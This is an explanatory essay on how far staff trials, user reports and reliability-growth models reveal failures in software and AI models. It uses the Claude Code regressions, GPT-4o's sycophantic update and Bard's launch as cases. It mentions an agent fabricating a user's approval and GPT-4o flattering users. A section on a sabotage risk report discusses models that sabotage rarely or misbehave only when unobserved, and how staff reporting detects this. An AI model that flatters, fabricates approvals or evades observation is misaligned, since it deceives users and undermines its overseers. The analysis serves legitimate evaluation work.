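Percentages for beta testing, in which outside customers try a product before general release, are easier to come by. Most trace back to Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software quality for decades. *Defect detection* reproduces a table from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, adapted in part from a book that Jones published in 1986. Capers Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gave a later set:

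| Beta test | Lowest | Typical | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 sites (earlier table) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| More than 1,000 sites (earlier table) | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| External beta, any size (2011) | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The percentages are shares of defects. Capers Jones calculates the efficiency of all work before release as the share of defects found by then, out of a total that also includes those customers report in the next 90 days. If a team finds 90 defects and customers report 10, the efficiency is 90%. The method leaves out any remaining defect that nobody reports within 90 days, so it overstates the yield wherever rare failures matter. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* describes a company that counted missed defects for six months after each release. Its customers typically took 18 months or more to install the new version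 everywhere, and most of the bug reports came in after the counting had stopped.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. DevelopSense notes that Jones cited a large base of evidence, including about 600 companies and 12,000 projects. But one table of American averages appeared in his presentations from 2000 to 2013 with no changes to its numbers. *Applied Software Measurement*, The Shape of Code's review of one of Jones's books, shows that many figures that look like measurements were calculated from the number of lines of code. Jones was open about some of this. According to Kelly's *More facts and figures from Capers Jones*, he admitted that less than 1% of the necessary data was available.

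Those criticisms concern other tables, so the beta figures could have a better basis, but the 2011 paper gives little reason for confidence in them. It doesn't report how many beta tests its range is based on, and one of its worked examples contains an error. The example assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. It should add these new defects to the number remaining, but it subtracts them at three of the four test stages and ignores them at the other. With this corrected, about 835 defects reach customers, compared with 613 in the paper.

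None of the three rows covers staff testing. A beta site is a customer with its own equipment, data and habits, so by that count a company's whole workforce is a single site. The row for fewer than 10 sites is the closest match, but applying its 25–40% to a staff trial would be a guess by analogy, and the figures themselves may be guesses. The contrast between small and large betas is easier to believe than either number, because it would make sense if many defects appear only in particular environments. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) discusses faults that in-house testing cannot detect and suggests looking for them in the field, where the diversity of real environments can help.

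### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Staff testing should work well for Claude Code, because its makers are programmers who use it all day. But in the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse for many customers, and their complaints went on for about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three separate changes in the software and instructions around the models, and the models themselves had not changed.

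On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

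A change on March 26 was meant to save users money when they returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can draw on it later. The new code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people's usage limits run out faster, because the software could no longer reuse stored work. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

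The last change was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it on April 16 with an instruction to use no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

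InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the failure of internal testing to staff using different builds (versions of the program), a bug that appeared only in a particular state, and evaluations that were too narrow. This explanation fits the deletion bug and the brevity instruction better than it fits the change in effort. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster, but it misjudged how much customers would mind the loss of intelligence.

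The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding. It occurred only in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One concerned how messages queue and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the external builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

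Correcting for the usage mix would not have solved this problem. The correction multiplies each class's share of use by its failure rate, and it assumes that the rate is the same for staff and the public. Here, a staff member could return to an idle session just as a customer would and see nothing wrong, because another change was hiding the bug. If the failure rate among staff is close to zero for a reason like this, a longer trial finds nothing more, and the clean result is misleading. An operational profile for an AI product therefore has to describe both the user's request and the state of the software, including which experiments are switched on and how long the session has been idle.

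The brevity instruction went through several weeks of internal testing, but its effect was probably too small for anyone to notice while working. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks and an instruction lowers that to 77%. A tester would need to score about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Staff at a company with thousands of employees give the model that many tasks within hours. But they don't score the results or compare them with another version's, so nobody collects the data needed to detect the drop.

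Customers' reports eventually led Anthropic to the problems, though at first the company could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Stella Laurenzo, a customer, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. According to InfoQ, the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit closely match Anthropic's three causes, though the company's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. One customer still suspected that Anthropic's real motive for deleting old reasoning was to cut its costs, and another reported that the brevity instructions were still there after the company had announced their removal.

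Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. Many had been using a version for testing new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will test any change that might make the model less intelligent for longer and release it gradually. The company is also improving its automated code review, because Opus 4.7, unlike Opus 4.6, found the deletion bug when given all the relevant code.

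Staff who use the public build run the same software as customers, but their tasks and working habits still differ. Using that build would probably not have been enough to catch the deletion bug, which Anthropic had also missed on external builds. A gradual release addresses the remaining differences by testing the change on a sample of the public, although some of those users will encounter the failure before the company does.

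## Whether staff notice failures, report them and are heeded

An employee can use the same build as customers and hit the same failure without noticing it. If a model invents a court ruling in a legal summary, readers will notice only if they know the case law or look the ruling up, and people often ask a model so they don't have to. Programming failures are easier to notice, since a program that won't run is hard to overlook, and the engineers Anthropic interviewed preferred tasks they could easily check. A trial made up mostly of programming tasks may therefore catch most of the broken code but few of the invented facts.

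Other failures are pleasant for the user, so someone whose mediocre plan the model calls excellent has no reason to complain and may well give the answer a good rating. Some failures build up over weeks, and a ten-day trial ends too early to catch them. For example, a user may come to lean on the model for emotional support even though each reply looks reasonable on its own, which leaves no particular message to flag. Staff can also miss failures by agents because much of the work happens out of sight, as it did when Fable 5.1 made up a user's approval.

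### What trained observers miss

Usability researchers, who watch people use a product and list the difficulties, have directly measured how many problems evaluators notice. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together the evaluators listed 93 problems, but all four detected only 20% of them, and 46% appeared on just one evaluator's list. The average evaluator found roughly half of the 93, and a smaller share of the true total if all four overlooked anything. Severe problems were easier to see, with 41% detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

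This disagreement is called the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found it among both novices and experts, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. Agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 such results. It defines agreement as the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that either found. The median was 27% overall and 59% in the studies where everyone watched the same participants. If two evaluators' lists are equally long and their agreement is $A$, each has found $2A/(1+A)$ of the other's problems. That is 43% when agreement is 27%, and 74% when it is 59%.

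The lowest agreement in Sauro's collection was among four teams who tested a desktop calendar program however they liked. They reported 162 problems, only one of which was found by all four teams. Some of the disagreement in these studies may come from how problems were counted, because someone has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem, and only one of the studies defined how to do that.

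Employees in a staff trial probably notice less than these evaluators did, because they have their own work to finish and nobody has asked them to watch for problems. However, they know better than any observer what they wanted from the model. The closest comparison is with studies in which users report their own difficulties. According to MeasuringU, users in those studies miss about half the problems, especially in complex systems. Employees using language models may miss even more, because many of the models' failures don't interrupt the user's work.

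### Why people keep quiet about failures they have seen

*Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (2011), a study of a large business software product, lists three kinds of defect that customers tend not to report: minor ones with an obvious workaround, ones that disappear after a restart and don't come back, and known ones that they encounter again. Most failures of a language model fit at least one of these descriptions. Users can get around some by rewording the request, others disappear when they ask again, and it is already well known that models make things up.

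Good figures for the share of failures that people report are hard to find. In *Measuring Reliability of Software Products*, a 2004 paper from Microsoft, Jalote, Murphy and colleagues wrote that customers sometimes solve a problem themselves without reporting it, and that this is much more common with mass-market products, but they gave no rate. In a survey described in *Developers' Perception* (2024), 73% of programmers said they had reported fewer than 15 bugs in the past year. The paper presents this as a sign that programmers avoid formal reporting. That may be right, but fewer than 15 reports is low only if the programmers encountered many more bugs than that.

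Raygun's *Why Don't Users Report Software Errors and Crashes?* estimates that about 1% of users report errors. Raygun sells automatic error-reporting software, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure. The article also describes people who had complained to each other about a system for months without telling its developers. One replied "What's the point?" when asked why.

Employees surely report more failures than customers do. They know whom to tell, they often want the product to succeed, and many of them understand what a developer needs to know. But these reasons don't show how often employees report failures, and an engineer with a deadline may still just ask the model again instead of reporting one.

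### From failures to reports

The expected number of failures in a class of use was the number of uses $n$ times the class's share of staff use $s_c$ times its failure rate $r_c$. To get the expected number of reports, multiply by the chance $q$ that an employee notices a failure and the chance $w$ that an employee who has noticed one reports it:

$$R_c = n\,s_c\,r_c\,q\,w.$$

If each failure reaches the developers or gets lost independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is $1-e^{-R_c}$.

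If a failure occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 messages, spread evenly over all staff use, then the class includes all of that use and $s_c$ is 1. The hypothetical trial of 1.2 million messages should contain 12 such failures. If employees notice one in five and report a quarter of those, the expected number of reports is $12 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.6$. The failure would almost certainly occur in the trial, but the chance that the developers receive any report of it is only 45%.

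Both values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. With Raygun's 1% as the chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report falls to 2.4%. If employees noticed half the failures and reported every one they noticed, that chance would be 99.8%. A company that keeps logs could measure the product $qw$ for common failures by having reviewers read a random sample of sessions, count the failures and check what share of them employees had reported.

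The 45% figure also depends on the independence assumption. If employees always noticed one type of failure in five and never noticed the other four, the average chance of noticing would still be 0.2, but the chance of a report for a randomly chosen type would drop to 19%, because repetition doesn't help if nobody can see the failure. The evaluator effect suggests that noticing depends less on the type of failure than this. For 80% of the problems on those videotapes, at least one evaluator noticed and at least one did not, so showing a failure to different people helps somewhat. Flattery and other pleasant failures are probably closer to the case where nobody notices.

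Doubling any factor doubles the expected number of reports, and the costs of doubling them are very different.

| Change to the trial | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 45% |
| Twice as many uses | 1.2 | 70% |
| Employees report half of what they notice | 1.2 | 70% |
| Employees report everything they notice | 2.4 | 91% |
| Software detects and logs 60% of failures | 7.2 | 99.9% |

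Doubling the number of uses means delaying the launch by two weeks or finding another 3,000 employees. To notice more failures, employees would have to check answers that they now accept, which takes working time and makes their use less ordinary. Reporting is the easiest of the three to improve. *Bug Whispering* (2025) notes that filing an issue takes effort and some expertise, which puts off less motivated users, and proposes letting them record a voice message as soon as something goes wrong. Jalote and colleagues suggested polling a chosen group of users instead, using a form that pops up from time to time for them to tick the kinds of failure they have met in the past 24 hours. Polling also reaches people who would never have started a report themselves, although they must still have noticed the failure and remembered it.

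Automatic logging depends on software detecting a failure, rather than on people noticing and reporting it. Microsoft has logged crashes this way since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes its system, Windows Error Reporting, which records the state of a program when it fails and asks the user only for permission to send the record. Before Windows Vista was released, programmers searched its code extensively with automated tools, then fixed 5,000 more bugs that Windows Error Reporting had found in beta versions.

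Microsoft also used the system in a staff trial, giving a preview of Office 2010 to 9,000 internal users. Within three weeks, programmers had fixed the bugs behind more than 22% of the error reports. They spent another three weeks on fixes before any customer got a preview. In each Office program, the 20 most common bugs produced 30% to 50% of the reports, so programmers could use the report counts to decide where to start. However, the software may have put as many as 37% of the trial's reports in the wrong group, mostly by splitting one bug's reports among several groups, which makes a common failure look like several rarer ones.

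Across Windows, Office and other Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person. Microsoft explains that the automatic report contains the program's internal state, whereas a person describes symptoms. The two kinds of report may also cover different bugs, since crashes are serious and clearly wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that an employee's complaint is much more useful with the full session attached.

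Reports sent automatically can contain less detail. *Crash pings (Telemetry) and crash reports (Socorro/Crash Stats)* describes two sets of data at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Users have to choose to send a crash report, so many crashes are missing from that set. Crash pings are sent unless the user has opted out, which makes them more representative. However, they contain only a limited, safe subset of the information and are hard to interpret.

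The larger obstacle for language models is that a bad answer doesn't crash anything. Jalote and colleagues had already found that the wider the range of failures a company cares about, the harder it is to decide which events the software should record. An AI company has to use a detector, often another model that reads the staff's sessions, and detectors raise false alarms. If one catches 60% of the 12 failures but also flags one good answer in 1,000, reviewers will have to sort through about 1,200 false alarms to find seven real failures. The detector also has to be set up to look for roughly the right things. Staff reports remain useful even where everything is logged, because an employee can report a kind of problem that nobody had thought of.

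### The argument from ordinary staff use

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on reports from staff to argue that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to be sabotaging the company's work. Employees use the models heavily, in chat and in Claude Code, and routinely report surprising or worrying behaviour with a thumbs-down button or in an internal Slack channel. They usually use a new model more and more over several days or weeks before it becomes the default. In the first few days, they tend to be more cautious with it and especially inclined to report problems. Anthropic expected this kind of use to be one of the main ways it would learn of attempted sabotage.

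Most staff will notice and report blatant misbehaviour, such as a model deleting a colleague's work without being asked. If staff have a 90% chance of noticing each incident and a 90% chance of reporting what they notice, two independent incidents give a 96% chance of at least one report, which might be enough to start an investigation. Repetition also helps with less obvious behaviour. At the illustrative 5% chance that an incident reaches the developers, 59 independent incidents would give a 95% chance that at least one does, and a model that misbehaved regularly across a whole company would soon reach that number.

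If an incident has a 5% chance of being reported, a single one will most likely go unreported, and some kinds of sabotage need only one or a few. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions (ones that go against what its developer intended) in rare, isolated contexts. It separately considered a model that spoils a few important experiments, rarely enough that people overlook it. Misbehaviour is even harder to catch if a model acts badly only when it judges that nobody will check, and the chance of noticing an average failure is then no guide to the chance of noticing this kind.

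The early caution that strengthens the argument wears off. Employees watch a new model closely while they give it small tasks, but less closely once they trust it with long ones, so a failure that appears only in long, unattended work gets the least attention. The argument is about people who read what the model does as it works, so it applied better to Opus 4 than it does to agents that work alone for a day. Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.

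### GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers can also receive a report and do nothing about it. Because this is usually one decision about a whole failure type, it belongs outside the rest of the estimate. If $h$ is the chance that developers heed what they hear, the chance that a failure type is both reported and heeded is

$$h\,(1-e^{-R_c}).$$

Enlarging the trial or improving the reporting tools brings the bracket closer to 1, but the result can never exceed $h$.

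OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went through the company's usual checks before release. The fixed evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release evaluations measured flattery, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

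Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to hold back an update that had good evaluations and that test users liked, and it chose to release the update.

The users' approval was probably weaker evidence than it looked. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. The test therefore partly measured what the model had just been trained to do. OpenAI later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass. The testers' unease was one of the few signals that did not depend on those ratings.

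The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI, whereas the review had produced only hints of it. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

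OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give feedback, and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to find it fairly subtle.

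The testers look more perceptive in hindsight than anyone could have known at the time. OpenAI's account does not give the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If there were many, blocking every launch that felt off to a tester would stop a lot of good updates. "It feels off" is also hard to act on. If a tester had reported that the model praised a plainly bad business plan, and attached the conversation, a colleague could have tried 50 more bad plans the same afternoon. The failure type did not count as a find in the sense used here, because the people responsible did not recognise what the problem was.

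### Google's test of Bard in early 2023

Google's employees were much more specific. The company asked them to test Bard, its first public chatbot of the ChatGPT era, shortly before release. About 80,000 employees helped test it, according to a memo by the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported by Fortune (2023). That is more than 25 times the workforce of the hypothetical trial.

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, quotes Google employees' internal discussion of Bard. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could have caused serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.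 Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or got simple facts badly wrong.

In March, members of the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready and could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a limited experimental launch appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. On March 21, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Pichai told employees in a memo that day that "things will go wrong" as more people used it.

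The quotations come from screenshots and from 18 current and former employees, many of them critical of the company, so they don't show what the 80,000 thought on average. Some people at Google believed the checks had been sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The investigation also does not establish whether Google corrected the flying and diving answers before the launch. The waiting list and the guardrails were at least a partial response.

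Employees in this trial noticed the failures and described them clearly, and their warnings reached senior leaders, so the failures count as finds even though Google went ahead with the release. A larger trial or an easier reporting form would have done little to change that decision. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December, and employees said the leaders believed the public would forgive shortcomings in anything called an experiment.

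Ignoring reports can also reduce later reporting, because people who expect no response have less reason to write another report. A low $h$ on one model may well lower $w$ on the next. Employees working on AI ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and several saw new rules for the company's mailing lists and internal channels as a way of policing what they said.

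## What the rate of discovery says about failures that remain

Near the end of a staff trial, the developers have a dated list of the failures employees found. If employees reported 20 new failure types in the first week and three in the last, few would seem to be left. Software engineers have tried since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program. They plot the cumulative number of faults found against the amount of testing, fit a formula to this discovery curve and calculate how much further it should rise. They call these formulas software reliability growth models, because a program becomes more reliable as programmers repair its faults. In this theory each fault causes one recurring kind of failure, so faults roughly correspond to a language model's failure types.

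### From a slowing curve to a number

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. They imagined a program that starts with an unknown number of faults, $N$, each with the same chance $\varphi$ of causing a failure in an hour of testing. Programmers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. Before the $i$th failure, $N-i+1$ faults are left, so the program's failure rate is

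$$\lambda_i = \varphi\,(N-i+1).$$

Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, so the average wait between failures grows. If 100 faults each cause a failure once in 1,000 hours, the average wait is 10 hours for the first failure, 20 for the 51st and 1,000 for the last. A tester can use the recorded waits to estimate $N$, the initial number of faults. According to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), the method also requires failures to be independent and equally severe, testing to resemble normal use, and repairs to be instant and free of new faults.

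Goel and Okumoto turned the same idea into a smooth curve in 1979. Malaiya, in *Software Reliability*, derives it from the assumption that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still present. If $a$ is the expected number at the start and $b$ is the constant of proportionality, the number left after time $t$ is $a e^{-bt}$, and the number found is

$$m(t) = a\,(1-e^{-bt}).$$

The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches $a$. The number of failures found each week varies randomly around the curve's rise for that week.

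In 1984 Musa, whose operational profiles came up earlier, and Okumoto proposed a curve that never levels off. In their version each repair lowers the failure rate by the same *fraction*, because testers tend to meet the common faults first and the later repairs matter less. If $\lambda_0$ is the failure rate at the start and $\mu$ the number of faults found so far, the rate is $\lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}$. Since this is also the rate at which $\mu$ grows, solving for $\mu$ gives

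$$\mu(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta t).$$

The logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no total from which to subtract the finds.

To fit one of these curves, a tester needs the amount of testing and the number of new faults for each week. A computer then searches for values of $a$ and $b$, usually those that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. It can instead search for those that make the observed counts most probable. Subtracting the number of faults already found from $a$ gives the estimated number left.

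Say that a fit to ten weeks of testing gives $a=120$ and $b=0.2$ a week. The curve then puts the number found so far at $120(1-e^{-2})$, or about 104. About 16 faults are left, and testers should find about three of them in the next week. But other curves pass close to the same ten weeks of data:

| Curve | Found by week 2 | By week 5 | By week 10 | New in week 11 | New in weeks 11–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
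| Goel–Okumoto, $a=120$, $b=0.2$ | 40 | 76 | 104 | 2.9 | 16 |
| Goel–Okumoto, $a=140$, $b=0.135$ | 33 | 69 | 104 | 4.6 | 36 |
| Musa–Okumoto, $\lambda_0\approx37$, $\theta\approx0.021$ | 45 | 76 | 104 | 4.1 | 74 |

Even if the top curve is exactly right, the first week's count will typically differ from its expected value of 22 by four or five. With that much noise, an ordinary goodness-of-fit test on the ten weekly counts would usually accept any of these curves. Their forecasts for next week are roughly the same, but their forecasts for the rest of the year differ by a factor of more than four.

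Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives a real example of a curve that flattens because of its formula. A curve fitted to 14 days of failures in an IBM program bends upwards throughout, meaning that failures were arriving faster and faster. When the same curve is extended to 21 days, it begins to slow shortly after day 14, although no data from that period went into it. Huynh also tested one statistical procedure on 200 simulated histories that were hard to classify, to determine how many times the true curve switched between speeding up and slowing down. The procedure gave a single answer in only 22 cases, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

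### Wood's predictions at Tandem

Companies rarely publish both a prediction of this kind and what happened afterwards. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, did so for parts of four software releases at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Testers recorded their hours of computer time and the new defects each week, for between 12 and 20 weeks. Wood removed duplicates and false alarms, which made up 30% to 40% of all problem reports, and left out minor defects because testers seldom reported them. Wood then fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve and waited a year. The counts below are scaled so that release 1 has exactly 100 defects in testing:

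| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in first year of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 together | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four predictions were very close. The exception was release 2, a preliminary version that very few customers used, so most of its defects may not have had the chance to cause a failure. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and Wood got a better prediction by treating the two releases as one program that gained new code partway through testing. For release 4, Wood added the hours of other test groups that were reporting many of the defects. Wood made these adjustments during testing, before knowing the results, but the successful predictions still came from a method adapted to each release.

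The predictions also took a long time to settle. Eight weeks into the 12-week test of release 3, the curve predicted 109 remaining defects, and four weeks later it predicted 23. Wood found that estimates usually became stable about 60% of the way through a test. Even then, the 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining defects.

Choosing the right curve mattered as much as having enough data. Wood fitted nine curves to the 100 defects found in release 1, for which the true total after a year was 134. The Goel–Okumoto curve and two closely related curves each gave a total of 133. Curves on which discovery first speeds up and then slows gave 102 to 112, and two others gave 213 and 462. The Musa–Okumoto curve gave 160, but only because Wood chose a point at which to stop it. Estimates of the defects remaining therefore ranged from 2 to 362.

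The estimate of 462 may have been less wrong than it looks. It came from a curve in which some faults cause failures more often than others, which is more realistic than giving them all the same rate. A year of service would not reveal a fault that causes a failure once every few centuries.

Wood also compared ways of measuring the amount of testing, and only computer time worked well. With calendar weeks, the predicted total for release 4 was 457 in week 15 and 85 in week 19, while computer time gave 48 and 52. Counting test cases also did poorly, because some took seconds and others a day. For a staff trial, this suggests plotting the failures found against the number of uses instead of days. The number of words the model processes might be a better measure still, since a one-line question and a task that takes an agent all afternoon probably should not count equally.

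Growth models have not become standard practice, despite Wood's success. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), written for the US Department of Defense, concluded that they have "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because repairs introduce new defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on such methods because confidence in their results was too low.

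### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known data on rare faults in 1984. According to Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. Adams then grouped the faults by how often a single user would see each one cause a failure. The proportions were nearly the same in all nine products. On average they were:

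| Time between failures for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 or 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 or 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A third of the faults were in the rarest group, each causing one failure in 5,000 years of use. IBM learned of them only because it had so many customers. Across 10,000 installations, a fault that rare causes a failure about twice a year.

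Adams's proportions imply that if programmers repaired every fault perfectly at its first failure, a trial of such a program would find 19% of the faults after 100 years of combined use, and the repairs would remove 88% of the failure rate. After 1,000 years, the figures would be 55% and 98%. The true shares of faults found would be lower, because the table leaves out faults too rare for any customer to have reported.

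The remaining faults hardly matter to a single user, but a billion users would still run into them all the time. A fault can also stop being rare when people start using the program differently. A growth curve fitted early gives a poor estimate of how many such faults exist, because they almost never appear in the data.

The spread in Adams's table also explains why reliability improves so slowly. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, start from the chance that a fault with failure rate $\varepsilon$ survives $t$ tests, which is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. In a large program with faults of many different rates, those with rates far above $1/t$ have mostly gone by then, while those far below it cause few failures. Most of the remaining failures come from faults with rates near $1/t$. If every tenfold range of rates contains about the same number of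 faults, their density is $k/\varepsilon$ for some constant $k$, and the program's failure rate is

$$E(t)=\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{k}{t}.$$

The average time to the next failure is therefore $t/k$, which grows only in proportion to the amount of testing. With a $k$ of 10, a program tested for 1.2 million uses fails about once in 120,000 uses. To reach one failure in 1.2 million uses, the testers need 12 million uses in total, and they will find about 23 more faults on the way. Another tenfold increase in testing would reveal about 23 more. The number of faults found grows with the logarithm of the amount of testing, as on the Musa–Okumoto curve.

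Brady and colleagues say that, at best, a tester can expect the time to the next failure to grow in proportion to the total testing time, and some programs do worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

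### A worst case that needs no curve

The discovery curve depends on the faults' unknown failure rates. Bishop and Bloomfield avoided that problem by assuming the worst rates possible. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, published the result in the same year that Brady, Anderson and Ball first presented theirs at a seminar. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, gave a short derivation. A fault with failure rate $\lambda$ survives $T$ uses with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, and it adds to the future failure rate only if it survives:

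$$\text{expected contribution}=\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$$

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda T}=(1-\lambda T)\,e^{-\lambda T}=0\quad\text{at}\quad\lambda=\frac1T$$

$$\text{so each fault adds at most }\frac{1}{eT}\text{, and }N\text{ faults add at most }\frac{N}{eT}.$$

The worst fault causes about one failure per trial on average and has a 37% chance of going unseen. A more common fault would probably have been found already, and a rarer one would do less harm.

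With 100 failure types and the 1.2 million uses of the hypothetical trial, the bound is about 3 failures per 100,000 uses, or some 77,000 a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. This bound applies to the average across trials. In the worst case, the rate would vary from one trial to another, but with 100 independent types it would seldom exceed the bound by more than a quarter.

The calculation assumes that the developers see every failure and repair its cause immediately. If a fault must cause $d$ failures before someone repairs it, the bound rises to $Nd/(eT)$. In the earlier example, one failure in 20 reached the developers, so $d$ is 20. The bound is then about 6 failures in 10,000 uses, or 1.5 million a day.

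The developer must also supply $N$. An engineer can estimate it for a conventional program from the number of faults in similar programs, but nobody knows how many failure types a language model has. If $N$ were ten thousand, the bound would be a hundred times higher, and splitting one type into several also raises it. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtained a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the failure rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Earlier research had suggested this pattern for software faults, but it would need checking for a language model.

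### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

A trial in which nothing goes wrong is the best result a tester can hope for, and Littlewood and Strigini show how little it proves. For a tester who began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for a further time $t$ without failing, after running for $t_0$ without failing, is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

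After a run with no failures, the chance that an equally long run will also have none is therefore one half. If staff used a system 1.2 million times without a failure, there would still be an even chance of a failure in the next 1.2 million uses. ChatGPT gets that much public use in less than a minute, and the chance of a whole day at that rate without a failure would be about 1 in 2,000.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as airliner controls, for which the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A tester with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving the system even odds of running another billion without failure. Different statistical assumptions would not reduce that to a feasible length, so confidence in extreme reliability has to come mostly from evidence other than testing.

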